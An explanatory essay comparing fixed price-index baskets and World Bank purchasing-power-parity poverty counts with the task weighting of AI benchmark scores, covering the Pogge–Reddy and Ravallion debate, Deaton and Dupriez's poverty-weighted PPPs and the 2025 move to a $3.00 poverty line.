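# Does a fixed basket of goods misrepresent the people it measures? Purchasing-power baskets and the task mixes of AI benchmarks

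## What do a price index and a benchmark score have in common?

A price index summarises in a single number how a large set of prices differs between two dates or two places. The best-known kind, the consumer price index, is the usual measure of inflation. Another kind compares the cost of living between countries, and the World Bank relies on it to count the world's poor. An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a collection of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, with a method for marking the answers. Developers run a model on the tasks and publish its average result as a score.

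A price index and a benchmark score are both averages over a list. Someone decides what goes on the list and how much each item counts, so the average may poorly represent a person whose purchases or uses of AI differ greatly from the list. Economists have worked on this problem for prices for decades.

The parallel is limited because a price index bears more directly on people's welfare than a benchmark score does. A price index measures cost, so if the goods on the list become 16% more expensive, a household that buys exactly those goods needs 16% more money to go on as before, which is already a fact about its welfare. A benchmark measures performance, and a score of 90% on medical questions does not help or harm anyone until someone asks the model a medical question and acts on the answer. The effect then depends on what that person would have done without the model and how much a wrong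 answer would harm them. Inferring benefit or harm from the score therefore requires evidence that the score does not contain.

### Baskets, weights and price relatives

The simplest price index compares the cost of one shopping list, called the basket, at two sets of prices. Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, trace the first detailed account to Joseph Lowe in 1823. Lowe wanted the government to list articles of general consumption, with a yearly quantity for each, and to divide the cost of the list in a given year by its cost in a base year. This is a fixed-basket index because the quantities stay the same and only the prices change. Lowe thought the basket needed revision every five years. The International Monetary Fund's guide for statistical offices, *Introduction, Overview, and Basic Steps for CPI Development*, still sets five years as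 the longest acceptable gap between updates.

A basket of ten loaves at 2 each and one shirt at 20 costs 40. If bread rises to 3 a loaf and the shirt stays at 20, the same basket costs 50, and the index is 50/40 = 1.25, a rise of 25%.

There is another way to reach 1.25. The price of a good in one year or place divided by its price in another is its price relative: 3/2 = 1.5 for bread and 20/20 = 1 for the shirt. Bread took half of the original 40 and so did the shirt, so each has a weight of 0.5, and 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.25. This is no coincidence. Diewert (2020), in *Basic Index Number Theory*, gives the algebra, which goes back to Irving Fisher and Correa Walsh around 1900: multiply and divide each good's new cost by its old price, and the ratio of two totals turns into a weighted average of price relatives. For any number of goods,

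index = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each *w* is a good's share of the basket's original cost, each *r* is its price relative, and the weights add up to 1. Statistical offices like this form because they can measure the spending shares once and then collect nothing but prices.

Lowe's method doesn't specify which quantities to put in the basket. The Laspeyres index (1871) uses base-year quantities, and the Paasche index (1874) uses current ones. People tend to buy less of goods that have become more expensive, so the Laspeyres index is normally higher. Both are valid measures of slightly different things, and many official formulas average the two.

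### Purchasing power parity, with two goods

A purchasing power parity (PPP) is the exchange rate at which a sum of money buys the same amount of goods in two countries. It uses the same arithmetic as a price index but compares places instead of dates. The figures come from the International Comparison Program (ICP), a worldwide price survey based at the World Bank. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* gives the example of an apple that costs €0.60 in France and $0.50 in the United States. The price relative is 0.60/0.50, so for apples alone the PPP is €1.20 to the dollar.

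We can add a second good, a haircut, with invented prices of $20 in the United States and €10 in France. Its price relative is 0.50. A PPP for both goods together must lie between 0.50 and 1.20, depending on each good's weight. For someone who spends half their money on each, it is 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.50 = €0.85 to the dollar. It is €1.06 for someone who spends four-fifths on apples, and €0.64 for someone who spends four-fifths on haircuts.

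Suppose the market exchange rate is also €0.85, as in the World Bank's illustration. France and the United States then cost the same for the half-and-half shopper. The apple eater finds France about 25% more expensive, and the person with all the haircuts finds it about 25% cheaper, though all three face the same prices. Changing the weights while keeping the same items and measured prices is called reweighting, and here it is enough to change which country is more expensive.

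The ICP calculates published PPPs with a more elaborate formula than the simple sum above, though the weights serve the same purpose. According to the World Bank, the method weights the price relatives by each country's spending in turn, takes the geometric mean of the two results, and then brings in comparisons through third countries.

The choice of basket matters most for poverty counts. The World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025) put the threshold for extreme poverty at $3.00 per person per day in 2021 PPP dollars. *Purchasing Power Parity Exchange Rates for the Global Poor* (Deaton and Dupriez, 2011) describes how the Bank uses PPPs to convert poverty lines into local currency. In the example, $3.00 becomes €3.18 at the apple eater's rate and €1.92 at the other extreme. If the local poor mostly bought apples and the PPP mostly counted haircuts, the threshold would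 be too low and the count would miss some poor people.

### The same sum in an AI benchmark

Most broad benchmarks cover several kinds of task. A model's category score is its average result on one kind, and its overall score combines the category scores. The task mix is the set of tasks and their weights.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 800 on programming and 200 on health, and a model gets 90% of the programming questions and 50% of the health questions right. Its overall score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 50 = 82%. If both subjects counted equally, the score would be 70%, and for someone who only asks about health, the relevant number is 50%.

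This is the price-index formula with category scores in place of price relatives. Diewert lists what the maker of a price index must decide: which items to include, how to determine their prices, which transactions to count, where to get the weights, and what kind of average to take. Most of this list also applies to benchmarks, whose designers choose items, a way to measure each, weights, and an average.

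The spending shares in a price index reflect what some population bought, but the 80% weight for programming in the example reflects only how many questions the designers wrote or could find. That weight applies even if nobody ever decided that programming was four times as important as health.

### Whose basket is it?

A national price index applies one set of weights to millions of households that buy different things. The economist S. J. Prais examined the consequences in *Whose Cost of Living?* (1959). Ley (2005), in *Whose Inflation?*, restates the main result, that the standard consumer price index equals an average of separate household indexes, weighted by what each household spends. Economists call this spending-weighted index plutocratic, and they call an index that counts every household equally democratic. Kokoski (2000), in *Alternative CPI aggregations*, describes the spending-weighted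 version as "one dollar, one vote".

An invented country with two households illustrates the difference. The rich household spends 90 and the poor one spends 10. Food then doubles in price while everything else stays the same.

| | Total spending | Share spent on food | Amount spent on food | Cost of the same goods after food doubles | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich household | 90 | 10% | 9 | 99 | 10% |
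| Poor household | 10 | 70% | 7 | 17 | 70% |
| Both, weighted by spending | 100 | 16% | 16 | 116 | 16% |
| Both, counted equally | – | 40% | – | – | 40% |

The two households together spend 16 out of 100 on food, so food has a weight of 16% in the spending-weighted index, which rises by 16%. If the households count equally, food's weight is the average of 10% and 70%, which is 40%, and the index rises by 40%. The poor household's costs have gone up by 70%, and only an index that uses that household's own weights gives this figure. Equal counting comes closer to it than spending weights do, but still falls 30 points short because the other household gets half the weight.

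Real spending-weighted indexes also best match households that spend more than most. According to Ley, John Muellbauer found in 1974 that the household whose budget came closest to the British index's weights was at the 71st percentile of household spending. Angus Deaton's estimate for the United States in 1990 was the 75th percentile.

Statistical offices have a practical reason to accept this. As Kokoski points out, a spending-weighted index needs only average spending on each good, whereas an equal-weight index needs the full budget of each household in the sample. Economic theory favours neither index. Diewert and Ley both open with Francis Edgeworth's 1888 remark that there are "as many kinds of average as there are purposes". Martin (2022), in *Democratic Aggregation*, considers the spending-weighted index a reasonable indicator for the economy as a whole and finds equal weights attractive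 for adjusting people's payments.

The difference between the two indexes is much larger in the invented country than in real data. In Kokoski's American data for 1987 to 1997, the two indexes never differed by much more than one point. Between 1987 and 1990, prices rose by about 16% for the fifth of households that spent least and by about 12% for the fifth that spent most, but most of that gap had closed by 1997. Martin puts the average difference between the two kinds of index at 0.08 percentage points a year from December 2002 to June 2021.

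Ley's algebra explains why the gap can be so small. The gap exists only if households spend different amounts, those who spend more divide their money differently, and the goods favoured by one end of the distribution change in price differently from the rest. Poor people's larger food share does not create a gap on its own. If all prices in the invented country had doubled, every version of the index would have risen by 100%. All three conditions held in Hong Kong in 2000, when prices fell by 2.8% on the spending pattern of the lower-income half of the population and by 4.5% on that of a group near the top. The official figure for everyone was a fall of 3.7%.

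A small gap in American inflation is weak evidence about PPPs. Relative prices change slowly within one country, but the price of a haircut relative to that of a traded good can be quite different in a rich country and a poor one. Basket weights matter only when relative prices differ, and benchmark weights matter only when a model's scores differ across kinds of task. For example, a model that scores 82% on every kind of task scores 82% under any task mix.

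### Three ways to misrepresent someone

So far the problem has been wrong weights. The basket contains what a person buys, at the prices that person pays, but in the wrong proportions. Reweighting fixes this and takes little work. The National Research Council's *At What Price?* (2002) describes an experimental American index for the elderly that combined the ordinary price data with older people's spending shares. That index rose by 15.9% between December 1990 and December 1995, compared with 14.7% for the general urban index. Most of the difference came from the larger weight on medical care.

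Coverage, meaning whether the basket contains any items of the kind a given group depends on, is a harder problem. If a household lights its home with kerosene and the basket contains none, the index has no price relative for kerosene that could be given a larger weight. Diewert and Shimizu describe a related difficulty in ordinary inflation measurement, where a product on sale in only one of the two periods has no price relative. Similarly, if a benchmark has no tasks in Swahili, someone has to write some before reweighting can make the score represent Swahili speakers.

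The basket can also contain the right item, with the right weight, but use the wrong price for a particular person. The National Research Council points out that the American index combined clothing from Brooks Brothers and Walmart in a single figure for men's suits. Poorer people often buy cheaper brands in different shops and may pay a different price even for the same article, but the price data came from retailers and did not show who had paid what. Janet Norwood, a former head of the agency that produces the index, told a Senate committee in 1995 that the agency did not know whether the elderly faced higher inflation, because it had no prices for the things they bought. Martin's figure of 0.08 points has the same weakness, because it is based on the assumption that households in the same area face identical price changes within each category. Martin expects the true gap to be larger.

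Better measurement is possible, but it requires collecting more prices. India, which Ley cites as a country that goes beyond reweighting, runs separate indexes for industrial workers, rural households, agricultural labourers and urban non-manual workers. In January 2001 annual inflation was 5.8% for the urban non-manual group and −2.0% for rural households. A full American version would be a large undertaking. According to the National Research Council, five income groups and five age groups would require prices for 25 separate populations, before any division by region.

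An AI benchmark might mismeasure people by asking its health questions in clear textbook English with all the relevant facts supplied. A model could answer 90% of those questions correctly but give good answers much less often to a frightened person who types half a sentence and leaves out the important symptom. The score would be too high for that person even if the benchmark contained only health questions.

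Deaton and Dupriez make the same distinction for PPPs and the poor. The weights could be wrong, since people near the poverty line divide their spending differently from the nation as a whole. The prices could also be wrong, since the ICP collects national averages that may not be what the poor pay.

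## Do the World Bank's price comparisons reflect what poor people buy?

The World Bank counts the extremely poor using PPPs based on the consumption of each country's whole population, including people who own cars and fly abroad on holiday. The Bank uses these PPPs at more than one step between the first price survey and the final count, and whether their broad coverage distorts the count depends on which steps those are.

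### From shop prices to a number of people

The ICP starts with a common list of goods and services, for which 176 countries supplied prices in the 2021 round. It groups the items into basic headings, such as "butter and margarine," which are the narrowest categories with their own spending weights. Each weight reflects the whole country's spending on that heading and comes from the national accounts, the statistics that governments use to calculate gross domestic product. These accounts don't separate spending on butter from spending on margarine. The ICP then combines the price relatives for all the headings into one PPP for each country.

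These weights follow the "one dollar, one vote" rule, so richer people's spending counts for more. Spending in richer countries also affects the comparisons. In *Absolute Poverty*, the economic historian Robert Allen (2017) points out that a standard formula for comparing Niger with the United States averages the two countries' spending shares, which brings in many goods and services that poor people in Niger never consume.

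The poverty line comes from governments. According to Allen, a poor country usually sets its national line by choosing a calorie requirement, often 2,100 a day, and finding the income group in its household survey that eats that much on average. The line is that group's total spending per person, on food and everything else.

World Bank staff then express each national line in PPP dollars by working backwards from the country's official poverty rate. Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains the method with figures for Ethiopia, where the official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the Bank's data on Ethiopian consumption, 23.5% of people lived on $2.59 a day or less in 2021 PPP dollars, so Ethiopia's line is $2.59. The lines of low-income countries range from about $1.50 to $5. The Bank had usable lines for 23 such countries in 2025 and took the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04. It rounded this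 to the nearest ten cents to get the current international poverty line of $3.00.

To count the poor, the Bank applies that line to every country's household survey. Converting the line into local currency gives the same result as converting households' consumption into dollars. Because countries run their surveys in different years, Bank staff use growth rates from the national accounts to adjust the survey figures to a common year. They assume that everyone's consumption in a country grew at the same rate, so the count does not show whether the poor fell behind after the last survey.

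The World Bank notes that PPPs are used both to put national poverty lines on a common scale and to make households' consumption comparable across countries. As a result, some errors cancel out. Suppose a poor country's own line is 30 pesos a day and its PPP is 10 pesos to the dollar, so that its line is $3. A PPP based on what poor people buy might be 15 pesos to the dollar, which would make the line worth only $2. If the same correction applied to every poor country, the international line would also fall from $3 to $2. Converted back at 15 pesos to the dollar, it would still be 30 pesos, so the number of people counted as poor would stay the same. The count is wrong when PPPs misstate poor people's costs by more in some countries than in others.

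### How one dollar became three

The first attempts at a global poverty line date from the 1970s. Reddy and Lahoti (2016) describe one that the World Bank used in its 1980 *World Development Report*, based on the 45th percentile of India's income distribution. For the dollar-a-day line of 1990, Martin Ravallion and two colleagues collected national poverty lines from 33 countries, converted them with PPPs and plotted them against average consumption. The lines of the six poorest countries lay close to $1 a day. Allen and the World Bank describe later versions, which used different groups of countries and different averages.

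| International line, per day | Year of PPP prices | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 1985 | Cluster of the six poorest countries among 33 |
| $1.08 | 1993 | Median of the ten lowest of the 33 lines |
| $1.25 | 2005 | Lines of the 15 poorest countries among 74 |
| $1.90 | 2011 | The same 15 lines, updated for inflation in each country (average $1.88) |
| $2.15 | 2017 | Median of 28 low-income countries |
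| $3.00 | 2021 | Median of 23 low-income countries ($3.04) |

Much of the increase from row to row is due to inflation, but the choice of countries also matters. Allen repeats an example from Angus Deaton. India was in the original group of poor countries but had grown too rich for the group of 15 behind the $1.25 line. Its own poverty line was very low, so removing India raised the average. India's growth therefore increased the number of people counted as poor, in India and elsewhere.

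### Equivalent over which goods?

The best-known attack on this procedure came from the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Sanjay Reddy (2002), who argue that "equivalent purchasing power" has no definite meaning until someone says which goods the money is supposed to buy. The World Bank's PPPs cover all goods, including ones the poor do not buy, such as cars, plane tickets and stereos.

Their main example compares the prices of food and services in India and the United States. Basic food costs about thirty times as many rupees in India as it does dollars in the United States, while services such as haircuts and drivers cost about three times as many. A PPP for general consumption might then be about 10 rupees to the dollar. At that rate, an Indian who lives on 10 rupees a day counts as having a dollar a day, but those 10 rupees buy only a third of the food that a dollar buys in the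 United States. They also buy more than three times as many haircuts, but that is little use to someone who has to spend nearly everything on food.

The result depends on the weights. A geometric average that counts food and services equally gives √(30 × 3), or about 9.5 rupees to the dollar. If food instead gets a weight of 70%, the share Reddy and Pogge elsewhere give as typical of poor households, the average is about 15 rupees. A poverty line of one dollar a day would then be about 15 rupees in India, about 50% higher than in the example.

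World Bank economists do not dispute the underlying price pattern. In a post on the 2021 figures, the World Bank attributes the lower cost of living in poor countries to services that people cannot trade across borders. The argument about cars and plane tickets is less convincing, at least as an explanation of why the count would be too low. Pogge and Reddy say that easily traded goods cost about the same everywhere at market exchange rates. A car is therefore expensive in a poor country relative to almost everything else sold there. Including it raises the PPP, which makes poor people's money appear to buy less and partly offsets the effect of cheap services. Theory alone cannot settle how far a PPP for the poor would differ from the general one.

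Pogge and Reddy offered some evidence by converting the Bank's dollar-a-day line into local currencies with PPPs for food, or for bread and cereals alone. This raised poor countries' poverty lines by an average of 31% to 40%, depending on the year and the choice of foods. In the few countries where they could also recount the poor, the number rose by a similar proportion.

But this calculation keeps the line at one dollar, so it includes uniform error that would cancel out if the Bank reset the line using the same food PPPs. In a later reply, *How Not to Count the Poor!*, Reddy and Pogge (2002) report that they followed the Bank's own procedure with food PPPs from start to finish and still found higher national lines than the Bank did. This result is stronger, though food is still only part of what poor people need. They wrote, however, that if the Bank adopted a better definition of poverty,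 the resulting count was "entirely unknown".

They also doubted the trend. As the world grows richer, people spend a larger share of their money on services, so services gain weight in the PPPs. In the two-good example, the PPP might fall from 10 rupees to 8 even if no prices changed. With a geometric average, this happens if food's weight drops from about 52% to 43%. If the Bank kept its line at one dollar, the Indian line would fall to 8 rupees, although poor Indians would need just as much food. If it raised the line to $1.25, the Indian line would stay at 10 rupees, but the American line would rise by a quarter.

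Pogge and Reddy saw signs of this in the switch from the 1985 line to the 1993 line, which lowered the national equivalents in 77 of 92 countries. Those 77 had 82% of the group's population. In Mauritania the old line, adjusted for local inflation, was 257% of the new one, and in Nigeria it was 70%. A gradual worldwide shift towards services can hardly explain such large differences between countries. Poor price data probably explain some of them: China and India had taken no part in the recent price surveys, and plausible PPPs for China alone differed by a factor of two.

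### Ravallion's reply and the rejoinder

Ravallion, who worked at the World Bank, answered that there was a good reason not to price one fixed bundle of goods everywhere. "People consume very different things in different countries", he wrote, partly because relative prices differ. If the bundle contained wheat flour, for example, it would make people seem poorer than they are in a country where imported flour cost three times as much as rice, since they can eat rice. He argued that economists had developed the formulas behind modern PPPs because a single basket could not account for such substitution. He also doubted that anyone could agree on the contents of a global bundle.

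Reddy and Pogge replied that he had misunderstood the proposal. They wanted to fix the requirements and let the goods vary. The food requirement could be an amount of calories and micronutrients, which people would get from wheat in one region and rice in another. Large federal countries already did this for their national poverty lines, and India's was one of many based on calories. They thought it was reasonable to leave the basket vague when comparing the size of economies, but not when measuring absolute poverty, because there one can say what the money is for.

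This answers the point about wheat and rice, but it is a weaker answer to Ravallion's doubt about agreement. According to Allen, Anthony Atkinson, who led a commission that advised the Bank on measuring poverty, found that the calorie standards of ten poor countries ranged from 2,030 to 3,000 per adult a day. Reddy and Pogge accepted that people would argue over the details and suggested publishing a range of estimates instead of a single number. A calorie requirement also doesn't determine which foods to price, since the cheapest foods that provide 2,100 calories may be quite different from the foods people actually eat. Allen later chose the cheapest local diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements.

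Ravallion pointed out that the geometric mean inside the PPP formula, known as the Fisher index, measures exactly how much more money someone would need in one place to be as well off as in the other, if consumers' preferences take a mathematical form called quadratic. Reddy and Pogge objected that the Bank's PPPs come from a many-country method called EKS, which builds on the Fisher index but does not inherit this interpretation. They also saw no reason to think preferences were quadratic. Even a perfect formula would still use the nation's total spending, so it would account for how the average consumer substitutes between goods rather than how a poor consumer does.

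Ravallion accepted part of the criticism. He agreed that the world needed better data on the prices poor people pay, and he thought PPPs designed for measuring poverty would be an improvement, perhaps weighted by the spending patterns of people around the 25th percentile. Reddy and Pogge objected that someone at the 25th percentile might be destitute in one country and fairly comfortable in another. Deaton and Dupriez later avoided this problem by taking their weights from poor households chosen for being near the poverty line.

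The two sides also disagreed about what the line was for. Ravallion considered it only a typical poverty line for poor countries, and he compared the charge of underestimation to complaining that a ruler was marked in inches instead of centimetres. Reddy and Pogge denied that it was typical. Using PPPs for bread and cereals, they found that official lines tended to be 0.64% higher in countries where consumption per person was 1% higher. The apparent agreement among poor countries on a figure near one dollar therefore depended partly on the choice of PPPs.

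### The price of mackerel in Zimbabwe

Allen also gives reasons to doubt the measured prices themselves. ICP price collectors go to shops, and in some countries they cover only the major cities. A small farmer who eats part of the harvest gives up the price the crop would have fetched, which is normally lower than the shop price, so the PPP may overstate the cost of food for this farmer. A labourer who buys tiny quantities from a village trader, however, may pay more than city shoppers do.

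The ICP also uses a single set of prices for each country. Allen warns that regional markets in China and India are so loosely connected that national average prices may not match the relative prices in any region. Housing is even harder to compare, and the 2005 round did not measure how much of it people had in Africa and Asia. The ICP instead assumed that housing added a constant percentage to their other consumption, which implied highly erratic housing prices.

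The ICP also has to compare like with like, so it matches the same grade of rice and the same kind of fish across countries. Its 2011 data therefore include a price for mackerel in landlocked Zimbabwe. Poor Zimbabweans do not eat mackerel, and Allen suspects it is sold only in some specialised shop in Harare, the capital. The price still enters the food part of Zimbabwe's PPP.

New weights would not fully solve this. If a statistician replaced national spending on fish with what poor Zimbabweans spend on it, fish would probably count for less, but mackerel would still affect the price used for fish, because the weights apply to fish as a whole and not to each kind. To correct that, statisticians would have to collect prices for the fish that poor people do eat. Deaton has suggested matching goods more broadly, so that the price of "grain" would be the price of wheat where people eat wheat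 and of rice where they eat rice. This is close to Reddy and Pogge's proposal, but it starts from the price survey instead of from human needs.

Reddy and Pogge did not think such prices would be especially hard to collect. Consulting firms already gathered the prices of luxury goods around the world to work out living allowances for executives posted abroad.

### What changed in June 2025

In June 2025 the World Bank replaced its 2017 PPPs with those for 2021 and raised the international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. It also recalculated poverty in earlier years (World Bank, 2025), which changed its figures for 2022 as follows.

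| | Poverty rate, old | Poverty rate, new | Millions of people, old | Millions of people, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 37.0% | 45.5% | 448 | 559 |
| South Asia | 9.7% | 7.3% | 186 | 142 |
| East Asia and Pacific | 1.0% | 2.5% | 20 | 54 |
| World | 9.0% | 10.5% | 713 | 838 |

The new PPPs account for less than half of the rise in the poverty line. According to the World Bank, they alone would have raised it from $2.15 to $2.50. The other 50 cents came largely from higher national poverty lines in low-income countries, and partly from changes in which countries count as low-income.

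Even the first 35 cents did not necessarily increase the number of people counted as poor. The new PPPs raised the line by 16%, from $2.15 to $2.50, but they also raised measured consumption in low-income countries by about 21% on average, because the 2021 data showed that prices there were lower than the Bank had thought. In the average low-income country, the new PPPs alone would therefore have lowered the line slightly relative to consumption. The direction of this change fits Pogge and Reddy's prediction about new base years, but the figures do not show whether a shift in spending towards services caused it.

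The increase in the number of poor people came mainly from higher national poverty lines. Several low-income countries, most of them in West Africa, had improved their household surveys to record more of what people consumed, such as meals away from home. Measured consumption rose without any improvement in living standards, and governments then raised their poverty lines to match. *Global Poverty Revisited Using 2021 PPPs and New Data on Consumption* (Foster, Jolliffe and colleagues, 2025) presents this as the main link between better surveys and the $3.00 line. The Bank's economists add that the higher lines mostly reflect better measurement of the cost of basic needs rather than more ambitious standards.

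A higher poverty line makes sense for a country with a new survey, because its measured consumption rises too. But the international line applies to every country, including those whose older surveys miss meals away from home. People there face the higher line without a matching rise in recorded consumption, so some may count as poor only because interviewers did not ask about everything they ate.

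Our World in Data, a website that publishes global statistics, calculated that the new data would show about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024 if the Bank had raised the old line only for American inflation, to $2.38. That is about a fifth fewer than the Bank's previous estimate. With the line at $3.00, the figure is 817 million. The new data on incomes and prices reduced measured poverty, but the higher line increased it by more.

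South Asia moved in the opposite direction mainly because of India. Indian interviewers used to ask households about everything they had consumed in the previous 30 days. In the 2022–23 survey, they asked about the last 7 days for perishable food, the last 365 days for five kinds of infrequent purchase and the last 30 days for the rest, and people reported more consumption. The 2011–12 survey had used both methods, so the Bank could recalculate the earlier year with the new method. It estimates that extreme poverty in India fell from 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23.

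An article in The India Forum (2025) reports that all the independent scholars who assessed India's 2022–23 survey found it not comparable with the earlier ones. If they are right, part of India's recorded fall in poverty reflects a change in measurement. In sub-Saharan Africa, recent surveys covered less than half of the population in the June estimates, partly because Nigeria had no recent survey. The World Bank (2025) added new Nigerian data in its September 2025 update and revised the global poverty rate for 2024 from 10.0% to 10.3%.

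None of these changes dealt with the objection about cars and haircuts. The ICP kept its 2017 method largely unchanged, and the PPPs still weight prices by the spending of whole nations.

### The count in 2026

The line was still $3.00 in the update of 22 September 2026. The World Bank (2026) estimated that 824 million people, or 10.1% of the world, lived below it in 2024, and projected 9.8% for 2026. Six months earlier, the Bank's estimate for 2024 was 847 million. Most of the difference came from South Asia, where a new survey replaced an extrapolation. In November the Peruvian news site Crónica Viva reported a figure of 811 million from the Bank's latest poverty report, with the rate unchanged since 2019.

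Our World in Data gives the Bank's 2026 regional estimates as 43% for Sub-Saharan Africa and less than 2% for South Asia. The South Asian figure is not directly comparable with the 7.3% estimate from June 2025, because the Bank has since moved Afghanistan and Pakistan into a group with the Middle East and North Africa.

The Bank's economists have defended the line against critics who find it too low to be useful. They grant that any poverty line is somewhat arbitrary but argue that a very low one directs attention to the people in greatest need. *Why an extreme poverty line is still needed*, a World Bank post from August 2026, converts the line to $675 a month for a family of six at 2026 prices. The economists' argument supports having a low line, but it would apply equally well to a low line that used different PPPs.

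The ICP plans to publish its next results in 2027, with PPPs for 2024 and revised ones for 2021. The Bank normally resets its poverty lines when new PPPs come out, so it may soon replace the $3.00 line.

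## What changes when prices are reweighted to the spending of the poor?

Pogge and Reddy objected that the World Bank's PPPs give weight to cars and plane tickets, which poor people do not buy. Economists can test this part of the criticism by keeping the ICP's prices, replacing each nation's spending shares with those of households near the poverty line, and measuring how much the PPPs change. Deaton and Dupriez did this for 62 poor countries with prices from the ICP's 2005 round. The typical PPP changed by about 4%.

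The 62 countries had 83% of the population of the countries in the global poverty count. For each, Deaton and Dupriez matched a national household survey to ICP prices for 102 of the 110 basic headings of household consumption. They left out the United States and other rich countries because those countries have no households living on about a dollar a day to supply the weights. American prices and spending therefore do not affect their count of the poor.

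### Finding the households near the line

Calculating a PPP with the spending weights of the poor is circular. We need a PPP to convert the global poverty line into Nepalese rupees and find the households in Nepal that live near it, but that PPP depends on weights taken from those same households. The global line is also an average of national lines, which have to be converted with PPPs too.

Deaton and Dupriez started from trial values and repeated four steps until the results settled:

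1. Convert the trial global line into each country's currency with the trial PPPs.
2. In each survey, average the budget shares of households whose spending per person is close to that amount, giving the closest households the most weight.
3. Combine these shares with the ICP's prices to get new PPPs.
4. Convert 50 national poverty lines with the new PPPs and average them, counting each country by its number of poor people. The result is the next trial line.

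The researchers worked in Indian rupees and started from India's national poverty line. Their calculation was a loop, which could in principle have more than one solution. They could rule this out only in special cases, such as for one of their index formulas when budget shares are linear in the logarithm of spending.

Researchers must judge how wide a band of households around the poverty line to use, because a wide band includes people who are not poor and a narrow one leaves few households to average. In Indonesia the widest band contained 22,760 households and the narrowest 1,916, but the sampling error was only 0.15% even for the narrowest.

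Matching the surveys to the ICP's headings was harder. Brazil's survey covered 6,927 items and Djibouti's only 39. Where a survey recorded butter, margarine and edible oils as one total, Deaton and Dupriez divided each household's total using the proportions in the national accounts. This gave poor households the national split within such small groups. China did not release its household records for the project, so Deaton and Dupriez built an artificial survey that matched China's published tables.

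The study had to drop rent. Few surveys estimate what an owner-occupied home would cost to rent, and rental markets are mostly in towns, so they provide little evidence of what a village house is worth. Dropping a heading amounts to assuming that its PPP equals the country's overall PPP. The study therefore leaves the question open for housing, a large cost for many poor families.

### How far the PPPs moved

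Deaton and Dupriez report their results as price levels, which are PPPs divided by market exchange rates, with India set to 1. The average across the 62 countries is about 1.4, so prices in the typical country were about 40% higher than in India.

They compared poverty-weighted price levels with ordinary ones from the same surveys, using the Fisher and Törnqvist formulas, two standard ways of averaging price ratios. The root-mean-square difference, a measure of typical size that gives extra influence to large differences, was about 0.05 to 0.07. Part of this was a general shift relative to India, as the average price level of the other countries fell from about 1.44 to 1.40.

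Other choices of method changed price levels as much as reweighting to the spending of the poor did, or more. Taking the weights from household surveys instead of national accounts, while still describing the whole population's spending, moved price levels by 0.05 to 0.08. In Chad, the correlation between the two sources' budget shares was only 0.09. The official ICP price levels differed by about 0.15 from every version that Deaton and Dupriez calculated for whole populations, because the ICP combined its regions differently and included rent and a few other headings.

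They also estimated the uncertainty in a PPP that comes from differences in relative prices between countries, which cause equally valid formulas to give different results. This uncertainty was typically 8% to 10%, about twice the effect of switching to poor people's weights.

### When new weights change an average

Poor people's budgets really are different from the national average, so the small effect needs an explanation. It follows from the formula for an index. If the old weights are *w*, the new weights are *v* and the price relatives are *r*, subtracting the old index from the new one gives

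change = (v₁ − w₁)r₁ + (v₂ − w₂)r₂ + … + (vₙ − wₙ)rₙ

When the weights change, the average changes by the sum of each item's change in weight multiplied by its result. In the earlier example of apples and haircuts, the PPP was €0.85 to the dollar for someone who spent half on each. Moving 30 percentage points of weight from haircuts to apples raises it by 0.3 × €1.20 − 0.3 × €0.50 = €0.21, to the apple eater's €1.06.

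Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the changes in weight add up to zero. Subtracting the same number from every price relative *r* therefore does not change the sum. If that number is the simple average of the price relatives, the sum becomes *n* times the covariance between the weight changes and the price relatives. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. The index rises if the items that gain weight tend to have higher price relatives than the items that lose it, falls if they tend to have lower ones, and stays the same if weight changes and price relatives are uncorrelated.

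Large changes in the weights can therefore cancel out. Suppose the price relatives are 1.4 for cereals, 1.0 for vegetables and 1.2 for transport, and that poor people spend 20 percentage points less of their budget on transport and 10 points more on each of the two foods. Reweighting the index to their spending changes it by 0.1 × 1.4 + 0.1 × 1.0 − 0.2 × 1.2 = 0. The ordinary index is accurate for the poor in this example, even though their budget is quite different and the price relatives vary widely between goods.

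The formula also implies that the change in the index cannot exceed the share of weight that moves multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest price relatives. In the example, 20 points of weight moved and the price relatives spanned 0.4, so no shift of that size could have changed the index by more than 0.08.

The Törnqvist formula averages the logarithms of the price relatives, weighting each by the mean of the two countries' budget shares. The same reasoning applies to these logarithms.

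### Food in a richer and a poorer country

Deaton and Dupriez work out a case with two goods, food and everything else. They assume that food's share of the budget falls in a straight line as the logarithm of spending rises. The slope, which they put at about −0.15 from typical estimates, means that the share falls by about 10 percentage points each time spending doubles. If both countries have the same slope and the poverty line is the same fraction of mean spending in each, then

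ln(poverty-weighted PPP ÷ ordinary PPP) = slope × ln(poverty line ÷ mean spending) × ln(relative price of food)

The relative price of food here is the ratio of food prices to other prices in the poorer country, divided by the same ratio in the richer one. Mean spending is an average that gives more weight to people who spend more, because the ordinary PPP does too.

If the poverty line is half of mean spending, the slope of −0.15 means that households at the line spend about 10 percentage points more of their budget on food than the ordinary weights imply (−0.15 × ln 0.5 = 0.104). If food is also 50% more expensive relative to other goods in the poorer country, the poverty-weighted PPP is about 4% higher than the ordinary one (0.104 × ln 1.5 = 0.042).

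If food has the same relative price in both countries, the last term is ln 1 = 0 and the PPP does not change, however much more of their budget poor people spend on food.

The next table shows variations on the example. When the ratio of mean spending to the poverty line differs between the two countries, the formula uses the average of the two logarithms. In the last row, mean spending in the rich country is 40 times the poverty line.

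| Countries compared | Extra weight on food, average of the two | Food relatively dearer in the poorer country by | Rise in the PPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poor countries | 10 points | 0% | 0% |
| Two poor countries | 10 points | 10% | 1% |
| A poor country and a less poor one | 10 points | 50% | 4% |
| A poor country and a rich one | 33 points | 50% | 14% |

Both the change in weights and the difference in relative prices are larger when one country is much richer than the other. Someone at the global poverty line would be far below the average in a rich country, so the weights have to change a great deal. Relative prices differ more because services are much cheaper in poor countries. Among poor countries, the weights shift towards food nearly everywhere, but there is no strong reason for food to be relatively more expensive in one than in another, so some PPPs go up a little and others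 go down.

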